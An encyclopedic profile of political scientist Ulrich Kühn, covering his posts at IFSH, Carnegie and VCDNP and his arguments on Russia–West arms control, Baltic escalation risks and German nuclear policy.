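# Ulrich Kühn: Career and Work on Arms Control, Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies

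## Who is Ulrich Kühn, and which posts has he held?

Ulrich Kühn is a German political scientist who works on arms control, nuclear weapons and European security. His post is at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH, from its German initials) at the University of Hamburg, where he heads a research area called Arms Control and Emerging Technologies. Emerging technologies are new technologies with military uses that armed forces do not yet field widely, such as military AI, quantum sensing and hypersonic weapons. Kühn previously worked for the German foreign ministry, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington and a research centre in Vienna. He founded the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts on nuclear arms control. He has published more than 100 articles, according to the European Leadership Network's short biography,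 *Ulrich Kühn*.

Arms control means agreed or reciprocal limits on weapons, or on how states deploy and use them, meant to reduce the risk or harm of war. States can set these limits by treaty, or each side can hold back as long as the other does. Disarmament aims to eliminate weapons, while arms control often lets states keep them but caps their number, keeps them away from a border or opens them to inspection. Some agreements do both. The 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and it lasted until the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019.

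Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Germany has no nuclear weapons and relies on extended deterrence, the American promise to deter attacks on allies as well as on the United States. In *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence*, the outline of a Harvard course, Bunn (2024) writes that nuclear-armed states and the allies they protect regard these weapons as essential to their security, yet deterrence could fail at any time, with devastating results. Much arms control accepts deterrence and tries to stop it from failing through a false alarm, a misread exercise or a race to build more missiles. Most of Kühn's jobs have involved both arms control and deterrence.

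### Bonn, Hamburg and the foreign ministry

Kühn's first degree was a Magister Artium in medieval and modern history and German literature from the University of Bonn, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Ulrich Kühn*. He then took a master's degree in peace research and security policy at the University of Hamburg. IFSH coordinates the university's master's course in this field, which it launched in 2002. Kühn's published biographies give no year for either degree.

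When Kühn joined the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), its announcement said that he had worked at Germany's Federal Foreign Office before his research posts, as an analyst on nuclear arms control and disarmament (VCDNP, 2017). In 2011 the United Nations gave him a Disarmament Fellowship, a place on its training programme mainly for young diplomats. It is unclear whether he was still at the ministry by then.

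He then held fellowships at two Hamburg institutions, the Helmut Schmidt University and IFSH. The university, also called the University of the Federal Armed Forces Hamburg, educates officers of the German armed forces. At IFSH, he set up and led the Deep Cuts Commission. The institute, founded in 1971, studies the conditions for peace and security in Germany, Europe and beyond. Unusually for a political research institute, it employs physicists as well as social scientists and historians, because answering questions such as how to check that a warhead is real takes both kinds of expertise.

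Kühn received his doctorate in political science, summa cum laude, from the University of Hamburg in 2015, according to IFSH's *Dr. Ulrich Kühn*. His thesis was on the rise and decay of cooperative arms control in Europe since 1973, and a largely identical version appeared as a book in 2020.

### Washington, Vienna and the return

Kühn was a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow at Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank, from 2016 to 2017, according to the dates in the Belfer Center's *Ulrich Kühn*. The fellowship gives researchers time to write on a nuclear question, and he used his for a long study of how a clash between NATO and Russia around the Baltic might escalate.

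He moved to VCDNP in November 2017 as a senior research associate. The centre is a non-governmental organisation run by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American institute. Vienna suits this work because the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which many of Europe's military transparency agreements belong, are based there. VCDNP did not tie his post to a single project, and it listed his subjects as ranging from nuclear non-proliferation to the OSCE. Its director at the time, Laura Rockwood, expected his experience to strengthen the centre's "independent analysis and dialogue". The Belgrade Security Forum's *Ulrich Kühn*, a speaker's biography from these years, also lists him as a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, so he wrote for the think tank while holding his main job elsewhere.

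Nobody seems to have published the date of his return to Hamburg. He was back by 17 March 2019, when the Estonian think tank ICDS last updated its biography of him, *Ulrich Kühn*. It lists him as deputy head of IFAR, the IFSH working group on disarmament, arms control and risk technologies. IFSH's annual report names many of the researchers who joined during 2019 but not Kühn, so he had probably returned before the year began.

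Kühn was most likely promoted in the autumn of 2019, when he succeeded Götz Neuneck as head of the working group. Neuneck, a physicist who had been at IFSH for 30 years, was still head of the group's new flagship project in May 2019, when he spoke at the launch event described in VCDNP's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*. IFSH held his farewell in mid-October. *Jahresbericht 2019*, the institute's annual report, records that Kühn succeeded him that year but doesn't give the day. An undated author's note at the IPS Journal lists Kühn as deputy head of the unit under its present name, so the name changed before his promotion.

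### The Hamburg programme and the ministry that pays for it

Kühn took over a unit that grew from four researchers to sixteen during 2019. Most of the growth came from a grant of four million euros that the Federal Foreign Office gave IFSH for 2019 to 2022. The grant funded a "research and transfer project" with the same name as the research area, Arms Control and Emerging Technologies. "Transfer" is the German term for getting research to people outside universities, especially politicians, officials and journalists.

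The project began on 21 May 2019 with a ceremony in Hamburg's city hall, where the foreign minister, Heiko Maas, gave the main speech. Maas said that the money should help to make IFSH one of Europe's leading centres for arms control research, and that arms control negotiations were too long and complex to do without scientific advice. In an interview that October, *Non-Proliferation and Emerging Technologies*, Kühn (2019) said that the institute had just hired eight senior researchers from three continents, and that he wanted to found a "Hamburg School" of thought on arms control and new technology.

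The first phase had five strands: nuclear arms control and weapons of mass destruction; new technologies and "preventive" arms control, which tries to set limits before a weapon is in wide use; conventional arms control; the future of the European security order; and the transfer work. Researchers in the nuclear strand studied how to verify limits on missiles after the INF Treaty ended. They also built a virtual-reality simulation of a nuclear crisis, in which visitors to the Munich Security Conference in February 2020 could play the American president with minutes to decide. Others worked on the regulation of uncrewed weapons, weak points in computer networks and the crisis of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. A separate project on algorithms and artificial intelligence in warfare started in October 2019 under Christian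 Alwardt, with funding from the German Foundation for Peace Research.

In September 2019 the institute opened an office in Berlin's government quarter, its first outside Hamburg. Staff there inform and advise decision-makers in parliament and the ministries, according to IFSH's *Researching for peace* (2020). The Foreign Office therefore funds research at an institute that also advises the government. When the ministry held an international conference on technology and arms control in November 2020, Kühn's research area organised a preparatory workshop. The following month the area added a focus on international cybersecurity, which the Foreign Office also funded, according to IFSH's *Jahresbericht 2020*.

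IFSH says it conducts its research "autonomously and independently", according to *Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg*, a profile of the institute from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. It also has other backers, including the city of Hamburg. Kühn has published work that goes against the government's position. IFSH's list of his publications includes a 2020 article, written with his IFSH colleagues Pia Fuhrhop and Oliver Meier, on how Germany could become free of nuclear weapons. The government was then committed to keeping American nuclear bombs in the country, so the article is decent evidence that the grant did not make him adopt the government's views. The funding may have had more influence on which questions were studied. The project's stated goal, according to the IFSH leaflet *Research and Transfer Project Arms Control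 and Emerging Technologies*, was to find out how Germany could make cooperative approaches to arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament more effective, which assumes that such approaches are worth strengthening.

After an outside panel judged the first phase favourably, the ministry renewed the grant. The second phase brought 4.2 million euros for another four years, with Kühn and Moritz Kütt, who works on the technical side of nuclear verification, as joint leaders. IFSH's *Major success for Hamburg's arms control research* describes a further aim of training young researchers to close a gap in German expertise. IFSH counted 302 publications, 444 interviews and 204 "interactions" with policy-makers and decision-makers by the team of 42 researchers and support staff from 2019 to 2022. These figures measure the team's activity and cannot show whether anyone in government acted on its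 advice.

The second grant runs until 2026. In November of that year IFSH's page on the project mentioned two phases of funding and no third.

### Other duties, and the end of the Carnegie affiliation

Besides his research, Kühn is head of knowledge transfer at IFSH and sits on its extended executive board. The institute's transfer formats include the IFSH Policy Brief, a four-page paper for politicians and journalists (Kühn wrote one on the end of the INF Treaty), and short animated films on topics such as how an arms race works. He also sits on the international advisory board of the Peace Research Center Prague. In 2019 he and his colleague Johanna Polle built a partnership with the Norman Paterson School of International Affairs in Ottawa on what middle powers like Germany and Canada can do about new technologies as the international order weakens.

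Kühn's main commitment abroad has been to the Research Network on Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence, which is led by Managing the Atom, a nuclear policy programme at Harvard's Belfer Center, and was funded by the MacArthur Foundation. Angela Schlater, a programme officer at the foundation, said in an interview for the foundation that it wanted research to challenge deterrence theory as the main way of thinking about nuclear strategy. The network is more cautious, asking how to make sure that deterrence does not fail as relations between states get worse, and what could replace it and under which conditions.

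More than ten universities and research centres took part, in four working groups. One dealt with preventing nuclear war, one with ethics and law, and one with what might come after deterrence. Kühn led the fourth, on arms control and emerging technologies, with Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. IFSH's *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence* dates this cooperation to 2022 to 2024. The group's task was to study how new technologies affect deterrence and the established methods of arms control. In 2025, Kühn and Williams edited a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on governing such technologies. According to IFSH's *Closer Cooperation with Harvard University*, Harvard later made him an associate of Managing the Atom, initially for one year. The announcement is undated, but its position in the institute's news list suggests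 September 2025.

Kühn is no longer affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment, although several biographies still give the affiliation as current. Carnegie called him a nonresident scholar on 12 March 2026 in *Taking the Pulse*, a collection of expert comments on French nuclear policy (Momtaz 2026). IFSH's profile of him still listed the affiliation in April, which may have been correct at the time. By 20 November 2026, Carnegie had changed his title to "Former Nonresident Scholar" and stated that he was no longer with the organisation, without giving a date or reason. The affiliation must therefore have ended between March and November. The page for a Carnegie podcast of 22 April 2026, *Can France Be Europe's Nuclear Deterrent?* (Momtaz, Besch and Kühn 2026), now has "former" beside his name and that of another guest, Sophia Besch, but this does not narrow down the date because Carnegie probably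 relabels its contributors after they leave.

Kühn still held his Hamburg post on 22 November 2026, when IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* named him as head of the research area and listed 23 people, including visiting fellows and the staff of the Berlin office.

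## What has he argued about arms control between Russia and the West?

Kühn argues that arms control between Russia and the West had been failing for more than a decade before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He blames Russia for its wars and broken commitments, and the United States and its allies for not building a security system that treated Russia as an equal and for letting the agreements collapse. He has advised NATO to strengthen its defences while continuing to negotiate with Moscow.

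### The agreements and their decay

The argument comes from his doctoral thesis, *Cooperative Arms Control in Europe (1973–2014)*, in which Kühn (2015) asked what kinds of institutions made up cooperative arms control and why they were decaying. He uses the term to mean the linked European agreements on limits, transparency and security cooperation that governments built up from 1973. He left out the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. He read 36 agreements and 51 statements that American and Soviet or Russian delegations made between 1990 and 2014 to the OSCE and its predecessor, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE).

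He found that the agreements formed five "regimes". In political science, a regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in one area of policy.

| Regime | Examples | Purpose | Condition in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General commitments of the CSCE and OSCE | Helsinki Final Act (1975), Charter of Paris (1990) | Common principles for all member states | Mostly working, with internal dissent and slow negotiations |
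| Confidence-building | Vienna Documents (1990 to 2011) | Openness about military forces | Working technically, out of date politically |
| Conventional arms control | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE, 1990), adapted CFE Treaty (1999) | Lower force levels and no surprise attack | Deadlocked since 2002 |
| NATO's cooperation with Russia and other eastern states | Partnership for Peace (1994), NATO-Russia Founding Act (1997), NATO-Russia Council (2002) | Stability for the new states, preparation for NATO enlargement, a visible role for Russia | Deadlocked with Russia since the Ukraine conflict began |
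| Balkan arms control | Agreements on Bosnia and its neighbours (1996) | Fewer weapons and more predictability | Working |

Kühn calls the five a "regime complex" because they share principles, refer to one another and have overlapping members. As a result, trouble in one regime can spread to the others. He therefore criticises NATO for suspending its council with Russia in 2008 and again in 2014, when the two sides most needed to talk.

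Kühn defines "regime decay", following the political scientist Ernst Haas, as "the gradual disintegration of a previously routinized pattern of conduct". It can mean that states stop following the rules, or that negotiations that used to go quickly drag on for years. Kühn drew 13 indicators of decay from the academic literature and checked every agreement against them. Agreements showed 3.9 indicators on average. The most common were non-compliance, diverging interests and "issue linkage", where a government makes progress on one question depend on another. Russia accounted for a disproportionate share of the non-compliance. In the ten years before he finished, governments concluded only one new agreement, the Vienna Document of 2011.

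The count is good evidence of how widespread the problems were, but weaker evidence of what caused them, because non-compliance can be a symptom of decay as easily as a cause. It also counts a minor breach the same as a war. Kühn relies on the history to explain the causes, and the CFE Treaty is his clearest case.

### How the CFE Treaty failed

In December 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw large numbers of troops and tanks from Eastern Europe. He wanted to save money and get economic help from the West. The announcement opened the way to the CFE Treaty, in which NATO and the Warsaw Pact accepted equal ceilings on their heavy weapons and limits on how many each could keep in particular zones. Within two years the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union were gone, but the treaty's limits were still based on a balance between the two blocs.

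The United States was now much stronger than Russia, and from 1994 it discussed taking former Warsaw Pact members into NATO. Russia objected, so the Clinton administration offered it compensation: the Founding Act of 1997, an adapted CFE Treaty and a larger role for the OSCE. Kühn thinks this bargain worked for a few years but did lasting damage, because it tied arms control to the dispute over enlargement.

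The treaty also limited forces on Europe's northern and southern flanks, and Russia had found these limits too restrictive. When the US Senate approved a revision of them in 1997, it attached 14 amendments. Kühn regards the amendments as a turning point that few people noticed at the time. They led to the "Istanbul commitments" of 1999, in which Russia promised to withdraw forces from Moldova and Georgia. In 2002 the NATO states, led by Washington, refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia had kept that promise. Russia did not keep it, and in 2007 it "suspended" the original treaty, a step Kühn considers illegal. The NATO states partly suspended their own obligations in 2011. By then, according to Kühn's chronology, the dispute had spread to the Vienna Document, the NATO-Russia Council and the Open Skies Treaty. Russia left the CFE Treaty in November 2023. Kühn returned to the Senate's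 role in a 2019 article, *The End of Conventional Arms Control and the Role of US Congress*.

Kühn uses several theories to explain why the two sides behaved in this way. Realism, which treats international politics as a contest for power and survival, explains why Russia accepted unfavourable terms when it was weak and began to leave the agreements when its economy recovered in the 2000s. It does not explain Russian resentment, since a realist expects the weaker state to get less. Kühn uses research on norms to explain the resentment. The 1975 Helsinki principles were vague enough for both sides to sign, and each later quoted the parts it liked. Russia appealed to the "indivisibility of security", the idea that no state should make itself safer at another's expense, while NATO appealed to states' sovereignty and their freedom to choose their alliances.

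Kühn reasons that Russia is already safe from direct attack because it has as many strategic nuclear weapons as the United States, so its opposition to NATO enlargement is probably more about influence and status than security. He offers this as a question for further research, as he had not studied nuclear strategy or Russian domestic politics in any depth.

In the epilogue of his thesis, Kühn asks whether the West should share the blame for the fighting in Ukraine and answers, "it should not!" He argues that Western governments did not make Russia break its promises or reject democracy. But he criticizes them for failing to restrain their own ambitions and for ignoring the "skulking degradation" of the agreements.

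### Deterrence and engagement

In *Deter and Engage*, Kühn (2015) proposed that NATO return to the policy in its Harmel Report, adopted in 1967. Under that policy, the allies kept their defences strong enough to deter the Soviet Union and negotiated with it from that position. Kühn credits the policy with keeping communication open until Gorbachev changed Soviet policy 20 years later. He thought that by 2015 NATO was again relying almost entirely on military power.

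He did not oppose reinforcing the Baltic states, but he wanted NATO to stay within the Founding Act, in which it had promised not to station "substantial combat forces" permanently in its new member states. NATO and Russia never agreed on what "substantial" meant, though in 2008 Russia suggested a ceiling of one brigade, about 5,000 troops, in each Baltic state. NATO's new rapid-reaction force was about that size, and the other reinforcements rotated in and out.

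Kühn considered an open invasion of the Baltics unlikely and worried more about pressure short of war, such as propaganda, cyberattacks and the manipulation of energy prices. Much of his plan is therefore non-military. He wanted Estonia and Latvia to integrate their Russian-speaking minorities better, and he welcomed German support for Russian-language media that would compete with Moscow's. He also wanted the allies to help economically weak members, such as Greece, that Russia might otherwise win over with loans.

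The more controversial part was a pause in NATO enlargement. NATO would formally keep its door open, but Ukraine and Georgia would not join for some time. Kühn argued that the allies were not going to fight for Ukraine and that Russia could inflame the conflicts in both countries whenever it liked. Letting the two countries believe they could join soon would be "dishonest and potentially dangerous", above all for them. In return for the pause, Russia would have to stop its illegal actions and give its neighbours reliable security guarantees. In a footnote, he conceded that a pause might not be enough to persuade Russia.

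New Perspectives (2015), which had published the proposal, carried three responses in its next issue. In *The Harm in Harmel*, Ondřej Ditrych of Charles University in Prague called for "a New Containment" instead. Łukasz Kulesa of the European Leadership Network, who had commented on Kühn's draft, accepted engagement but warned in his title against throwing the European security order "under the bus". Irina Kobrinskaya of the Russian Academy of Sciences titled hers "A New NATO Strategy for Taming Russia". Kühn's reply, *More Realism, Please!*, argued for a more realistic stance in the debate on NATO's Russia policy, according to IFSH's *New Publication*.

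Kulesa's warning relates to a real difficulty in the proposal. Kühn insisted that NATO not compromise on the inviolability of borders, but he also wanted it to discuss with Moscow the "facts on the ground" that Russia had created by force. He pointed out that Germany had waited more than 40 years for reunification and the Baltic states more than 50 for independence. That is true, but the comparison implies that Ukrainians should accept a very long wait for the sake of other people's security.

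### How a Baltic crisis could escalate

*Preventing Escalation in the Baltics* (Kühn, 2018), the study from his Stanton fellowship, examines deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Escalation is deliberate when a government chooses it, for instance by firing a few short-range nuclear weapons to frighten the other side into stopping. It is inadvertent when one side takes a step it considers defensive and the other mistakes it for preparation to attack. Accidental escalation could follow a collision between aircraft or a technical failure.

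*Preventing Escalation in the Baltics* (Carnegie Endowment, 2018) argues that nuclear deterrence only partly addresses these dangers, because Russia also tries to weaken NATO without using force. In an endorsement printed in the study, the war historian Lawrence Freedman also pointed to the risk that Russian actions short of armed force could still end in fighting.

*Deter and Engage* already contained an example. Protests break out among Russian speakers in a Baltic state, and the police deal with them. The violence grows, and soldiers without insignia appear. NATO's members must decide whether this is an "armed attack" under Article 5 of their treaty, which commits them to help one another. The longer they disagree, the more Moscow gains. In 2015, Kühn proposed that NATO agree on the procedure beforehand and tell Russia how it would respond.

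The 2018 study recommends that NATO prepare for the whole range of threats, including those below the level of conventional war. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, the alliance should strengthen deterrence, make its members more resilient and reduce the risk of escalation, all while staying united. In the Washington newspaper The Hill that spring, Kühn (2018) wrote that the US administration should make avoiding dangerous misperceptions a top priority. He had also suggested a fallback in case the situation around the Baltics did not improve, which IFSH's *Commentary for The National Interest* describes as a "dual track" policy for conventional forces. The name recalls NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about Soviet ones.

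### The INF Treaty and the wider crisis

Kühn's thesis left out nuclear treaties, but he had dealt with them in the Deep Cuts Commission. In *Deter and Engage* he opposed calls in Washington to leave the INF Treaty or to station nuclear weapons further east. The United States was accusing Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, but it had not published its evidence. Kühn doubted that more weapons in Europe would make deterrence more credible, because that depended on whether Moscow believed that an American president would risk Boston or New York to defend Riga. More weapons would probably alarm Russia and divide the allies, he argued, and they would break an assurance that NATO had given in 1997.

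As the treaty collapsed, some people suggested that the European Union should open its own talks with Moscow. Kühn responded in a European Leadership Network commentary, *Arms control without arms to control?* The title suggests he was doubtful, because the EU had no such missiles to bargain with. IFSH lists at least four more articles by him on the treaty from 2019. The title of one, *Europe and the INF Crisis - Strength and Dialogue*, repeats the combination he had recommended to NATO four years earlier.

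In 2022 he and Simone Wisotzki edited a German journal's special issue on the crisis in arms control, to which he contributed *The Crisis of Nuclear Arms Control*. In an earlier short commentary for the European Leadership Network, he had divided the wider breakdown into three crises: a military crisis, visible in Ukraine; an arms control crisis, caused by wilful neglect of treaties; and a structural crisis, the decay of collective security. In a 2017 report, he, Shatabhisha Shetty and Polina Sinovets concluded that the urgent task was to stabilise and manage the confrontation between Russia and the West while it lasted.

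### After the invasion of Ukraine and the end of New START

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the hardest test of these arguments. Some of what Kühn wrote in 2015 holds up well. The allies have armed Ukraine but not gone to war for it, and Ukraine was far from joining NATO when Russia attacked.

That last point also counts against him, because Ukraine's accession had in practice been on hold for years and the delay did not protect the country. NATO had also tried something close to his mixture of deterrence and engagement. At its 2016 Warsaw summit, it decided to strengthen its defences and stay open to dialogue, which the Berlin Policy Journal described as "in the spirit of the Harmel report". *Assessing NATO's Russia strategy*, from the British policy forum Wilton Park, includes the harsher argument that NATO's restraint convinced Moscow that the alliance lacked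 resolve.

Kühn can be partly defended because nobody ever negotiated the deal he proposed, a pause in exchange for Russian guarantees. Russia has also not invaded a NATO member, so deterrence has held where NATO promised to fight. But as his own thesis implies, limits on troops and weapons could not have satisfied Russia if it wanted influence over its neighbours more than safety from attack. Kühn saw this in 2015, when he wrote that any new start would first have to settle whether the West was willing to grant Russia a sphere of influence. He also recognised that the Russian idea of order ignored the rights of weaker states such as Ukraine. His account of why arms control failed has therefore held up better than his proposals for reviving it.

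The 2022 invasion also casts doubt on how much a working CFE Treaty would have helped. In his thesis, Kühn said the treaty could have addressed the Russian build-up on Ukraine's border in 2014. Before the 2022 invasion, Western governments watched a much larger build-up and warned about it publicly, but could not stop the attack.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Kennedy (2026) notes in *Arms control, risk reduction, and the art of the possible* that no treaty now limits the size of the major nuclear arsenals, and argues that governments have agreed to arms control only to halt a race already under way or to continue an existing framework. He therefore expects no major agreement soon and recommends work on reducing risks instead. Kühn had warned in his thesis that governments cling to existing institutions and are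 reluctant to create new ones. If both are right, letting New START lapse was especially damaging, because a successor would have been easier to negotiate while the treaty was still in force.

Kühn has kept looking for forms of arms control that might work in these conditions. In 2023 he wrote with Moritz Kütt and Dmitry Stefanovich about using remote monitoring to check whether states obey limits on where they may keep their weapons. In 2024 he and Heather Williams published an article on "behavioral arms control" in East Asia, an approach that restricts what armed forces do rather than how many weapons they own.

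## What is his position on nuclear weapons in Germany and Europe?

Kühn opposes a German nuclear bomb and has doubted that French weapons could replace American protection. He is also critical of the present arrangement. In 2020 he co-wrote a proposal to withdraw American nuclear weapons from Europe, and in 2025 he co-wrote a chapter on what American protection costs Germany. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he has also studied why Moscow threatened to use nuclear weapons but did not use them.

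### Germany under American protection

Extended deterrence depends on a promise that is hard to believe, since keeping it could cost the United States its own cities.

Nuclear sharing is meant to make the promise more believable. The United States keeps B61 bombs at air bases in several NATO countries, and the host country's own pilots would drop them if the American president authorized it. Germany therefore has aircraft and crews for a nuclear attack but cannot order one alone. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Nato arbeitet an Plänen für Ausbau der atomaren Abschreckung* (2026) names the Büchel air base in western Germany as one presumed storage site. The German air force has ordered American F-35A jets to carry the newest version of the bomb.

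### The case against a German bomb

Donald Trump's election in November 2016 made some Germans doubt the American promise to defend them. Roderich Kiesewetter, a member of parliament from Chancellor Angela Merkel's party, proposed a European deterrent built on French and British weapons. A few commentators went further and wanted Germany to consider a bomb of its own. *Keine Atombombe, Bitte* ("No atomic bomb, please"), published in the magazine Foreign Affairs, argued against a German bomb (Kühn and Volpe 2017). Tristan Volpe, an American political scientist, was then Kühn's colleague at Carnegie.

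Kühn and Volpe expected that a German bomb would make Germany's neighbours fear its dominance and would break up European unity. Germany is too large for any single European country to balance but too weak to rule the continent alone, and its leadership in the euro debt crisis had already revived old complaints about German dominance. Supporters of a bomb thought it would let Berlin protect Europe without raising that fear.

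Even if the neighbours accepted the bomb, they argue, it would not deter limited wars like those Russia had fought in Crimea and eastern Ukraine. Germany would also struggle to convince Moscow that it would use nuclear weapons to defend the Baltic states, as Washington had struggled to do over West Berlin during the Cold War. Their nuclear arsenals had given Britain and France some independence from Washington, but both still relied on American conventional forces.

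Building the bomb would be difficult too. Germany had decided to close its nuclear power stations by 2022, so it could hardly disguise a weapons programme as a civilian one, and military plants would require too much construction to keep secret. The public would also object, as a March 2016 poll found that 93 percent of Germans favoured an international ban on nuclear weapons and 85 percent wanted the American ones out of the country.

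Germany would also have to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. One purpose of the treaty was to keep Germany from building a bomb, and Kühn and Volpe feared that the whole system could collapse if Germany left. Germany had renounced nuclear weapons again in the Two Plus Four Treaty of 1990, the agreement with the four wartime Allies that allowed it to reunify.

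They considered the danger of war with Russia the worst problem. Moscow would probably try to stop the programme by sabotage, killing scientists or even bombing the plants. If Germany succeeded anyway, its first few weapons would be within reach of Russian missiles. In a crisis, German leaders might feel pressure to fire first, before they lost the arsenal.

This last argument has held up best because it doesn't depend on what Germans or their neighbours think. The poll is weaker evidence now because it was taken six years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

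Kühn and Volpe wanted Germany to focus on conventional defence instead, through a common European arms industry and closer cooperation between European armies. They advised Washington to send another light battalion to the Baltics and to raise the possibility of ending NATO's open-door policy in talks with Russia. If that failed, the United States could return to containment.

### The reply to Terhalle

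Maximilian Terhalle, then at the University of Potsdam, made the fullest case for a German bomb. He argued that Trump had made the American guarantee unreliable and that Germany therefore had to be able to resist Russian nuclear blackmail by itself. He thought that even a fairly small arsenal would be enough, and that Germany's neighbours would accept it because they feared Russia and because the Second World War no longer had "real political weight".

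In *Germany's Nuclear Education*, Volpe and Kühn (2017) replied that a small arsenal deters only if it can survive a Russian first strike. Germany would need enough protected warheads, plans for using them, a command system that still works after an attack, and threats that Moscow believes. They complained that none of their opponents had explained how Germany would get these things. Terhalle had also admitted that talk of a German bomb was partly meant to remind Washington what abandoning NATO would lead to. Volpe and Kühn thought this bluff was too poorly prepared to be credible and would likely give American isolationists an excuse to leave.

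Their complaint is a little too broad. According to a history of the debate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Terhalle also wanted the German navy to have nuclear-armed submarines in the Baltic Sea. Submarines are the usual way to protect a small arsenal, but they take many years to build, so they would not make the early period any less dangerous.

The harder problem is what Germany should do if the United States leaves. Thorsten Benner, the head of a Berlin think tank, wanted a bomb only as a "last resort" in that case. Much of what Kühn and Volpe recommended in 2017 assumed that Washington would stay and could be persuaded to do more. They showed that starting a weapons programme while the US guarantee still held would be reckless, but not how Germany could withstand nuclear blackmail without it.

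### Three options and a broken taboo

Volpe and Kühn also rated the three options that Germans were discussing.

| | German bomb | Latent capability | French-led deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Very high | High | High |
| Risks | Very high | High | Medium |
| Feasibility | Very low | Low | Low to medium |
| Credibility as a signal to allies and rivals | Very low | High | Low |
| Neighbours' fear of German power | Increases | Increases | Decreases |

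A latent capability, or nuclear latency, means being able to produce the material for a bomb quickly without building one. It requires plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. The NPT allows both if they serve peaceful purposes and inspectors can monitor them. But Germany had given up plutonium extraction in 1990, and a 1970 agreement allowed it to enrich uranium only in a joint enterprise with its partners. Since Germany was also abandoning nuclear power, new enrichment plants would have had no convincing civilian purpose.

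The French option looked more realistic because France already has the weapons. Kiesewetter wanted German funding, a joint command and French warheads in other European countries. The German parliament's research service concluded in May 2017 that Germany could legally help fund another country's arsenal, just as it could take part in nuclear sharing. Volpe and Kühn saw two obstacles. France regards its weapons as the guarantee of its independence and lets only its president decide whether to use them. It also had fewer than 300 warheads, while Russia had about 1,550 deployed on long-range missiles and bombers and roughly 2,000 shorter-range ones. French doctrine provides for a single nuclear warning shot. If Russia seized part of Latvia and ignored the warning, France could only give in or threaten a far larger attack, "risking the loss of Paris for Riga".

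The options had little chance of success, yet the researchers counted more than 80 items of mainstream press coverage between November 2016 and July 2017. Kiesewetter, who had told The Economist that he wanted to remove "thought taboos", was the only politician who publicly supported any of the ideas. The researchers concluded that the debate was mainly an attempt by a small elite to get Germans used to thinking about nuclear deterrence. They feared that it might work too well and that groups from the Greens to the conservatives would each find a reason to favor nuclear weapons.

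Kiesewetter's remark is good evidence of his own motive but not of a shared plan, and Terhalle said he was trying to influence Washington. However, the prediction that the debate would return was right, as it came back in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024.

### Withdrawing the American bombs, or paying to keep them

If nuclear weapons cannot deter limited wars, that also weakens the case for keeping American bombs in Europe. In 2020 Kühn, Pia Fuhrhop and Oliver Meier published a proposal for removing them, in German in *Internationale Politik* and in English in *Arms Control Today*. The German title is about freeing Germany of nuclear weapons while Europe's security is "strengthened". The English title is about "creating an opportunity" to withdraw the weapons from all of Europe, which suggests a negotiated process rather than a sudden German exit.

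In 2024 Kühn edited *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, with chapters on deterrence, disarmament and non-proliferation. Its subtitle, *Atomic Zeitenwende?*, borrows Chancellor Olaf Scholz's word for the historic turning point of February 2022. The book concludes that Germany's dependence on the United States and its own conservatism still limit its nuclear policy. German leaders have adapted slowly and continue to pursue both deterrence and disarmament, although the two goals seem to conflict. Kühn wrote the introduction, the conclusion and a chapter on Germany's "puzzling" loss of nuclear latency, and co-wrote one with Barbara Kunz on German ideas about a national or Franco-German bomb.

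The foreword presents a different view, that of Catherine Kelleher, an American scholar and former defence official who had published a book on German nuclear policy in 1975. She did not believe that the United States would ever leave Europe. She thought a French-led deterrent "could work" if other Europeans found its form acceptable, whereas Volpe and Kühn had seen French insistence on sole control as a central obstacle in 2017. Kelleher thought that Berlin would have to lead, partly because France had lost influence, but that it was not ready to. She also suggested that Poland might join nuclear sharing, although Kühn had opposed moving nuclear weapons further east in 2015. She saw containment of Russia as the only option "right now", while Kühn and Volpe had treated it as a fallback if talks failed.

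In 2017 Kühn wanted Washington to strengthen its commitment to Europe. In 2025 he and co-authors contributed a chapter to *Atomic Backfires*, a book about nuclear policies that fail. IFSH gives the chapter's title as *Choosing U.S. Nuclear Protection: The Growing Costs of German Status Quo Policies*, which presents continued reliance on the U.S. commitment as a choice with growing costs.

### Why Russia did not use nuclear weapons in 2022

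Russia made two main rounds of nuclear threats during the first year of the full-scale war, according to a policy brief from CIDP, a defence research centre at Queen's University in Canada. It made the first at the start of the war to keep NATO from intervening, and the second in September and October to secure the parts of Ukraine it was claiming. President Vladimir Putin said that he was "not bluffing", and by annexing four regions he turned a war of conquest into a supposed defence of Russian soil, according to *Competition in Risk Taking* (Ethik und Militär, 2022).

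Kühn calls the second round the Fall Crisis. American intelligence then put the chance of Russian nuclear use at "fifty percent or higher", a figure the Belfer Center quotes in its summary of Kühn (2026), *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis*. Nobody can check such an estimate afterwards, because the absence of an attack is consistent with both a fifty percent chance and a much lower one.

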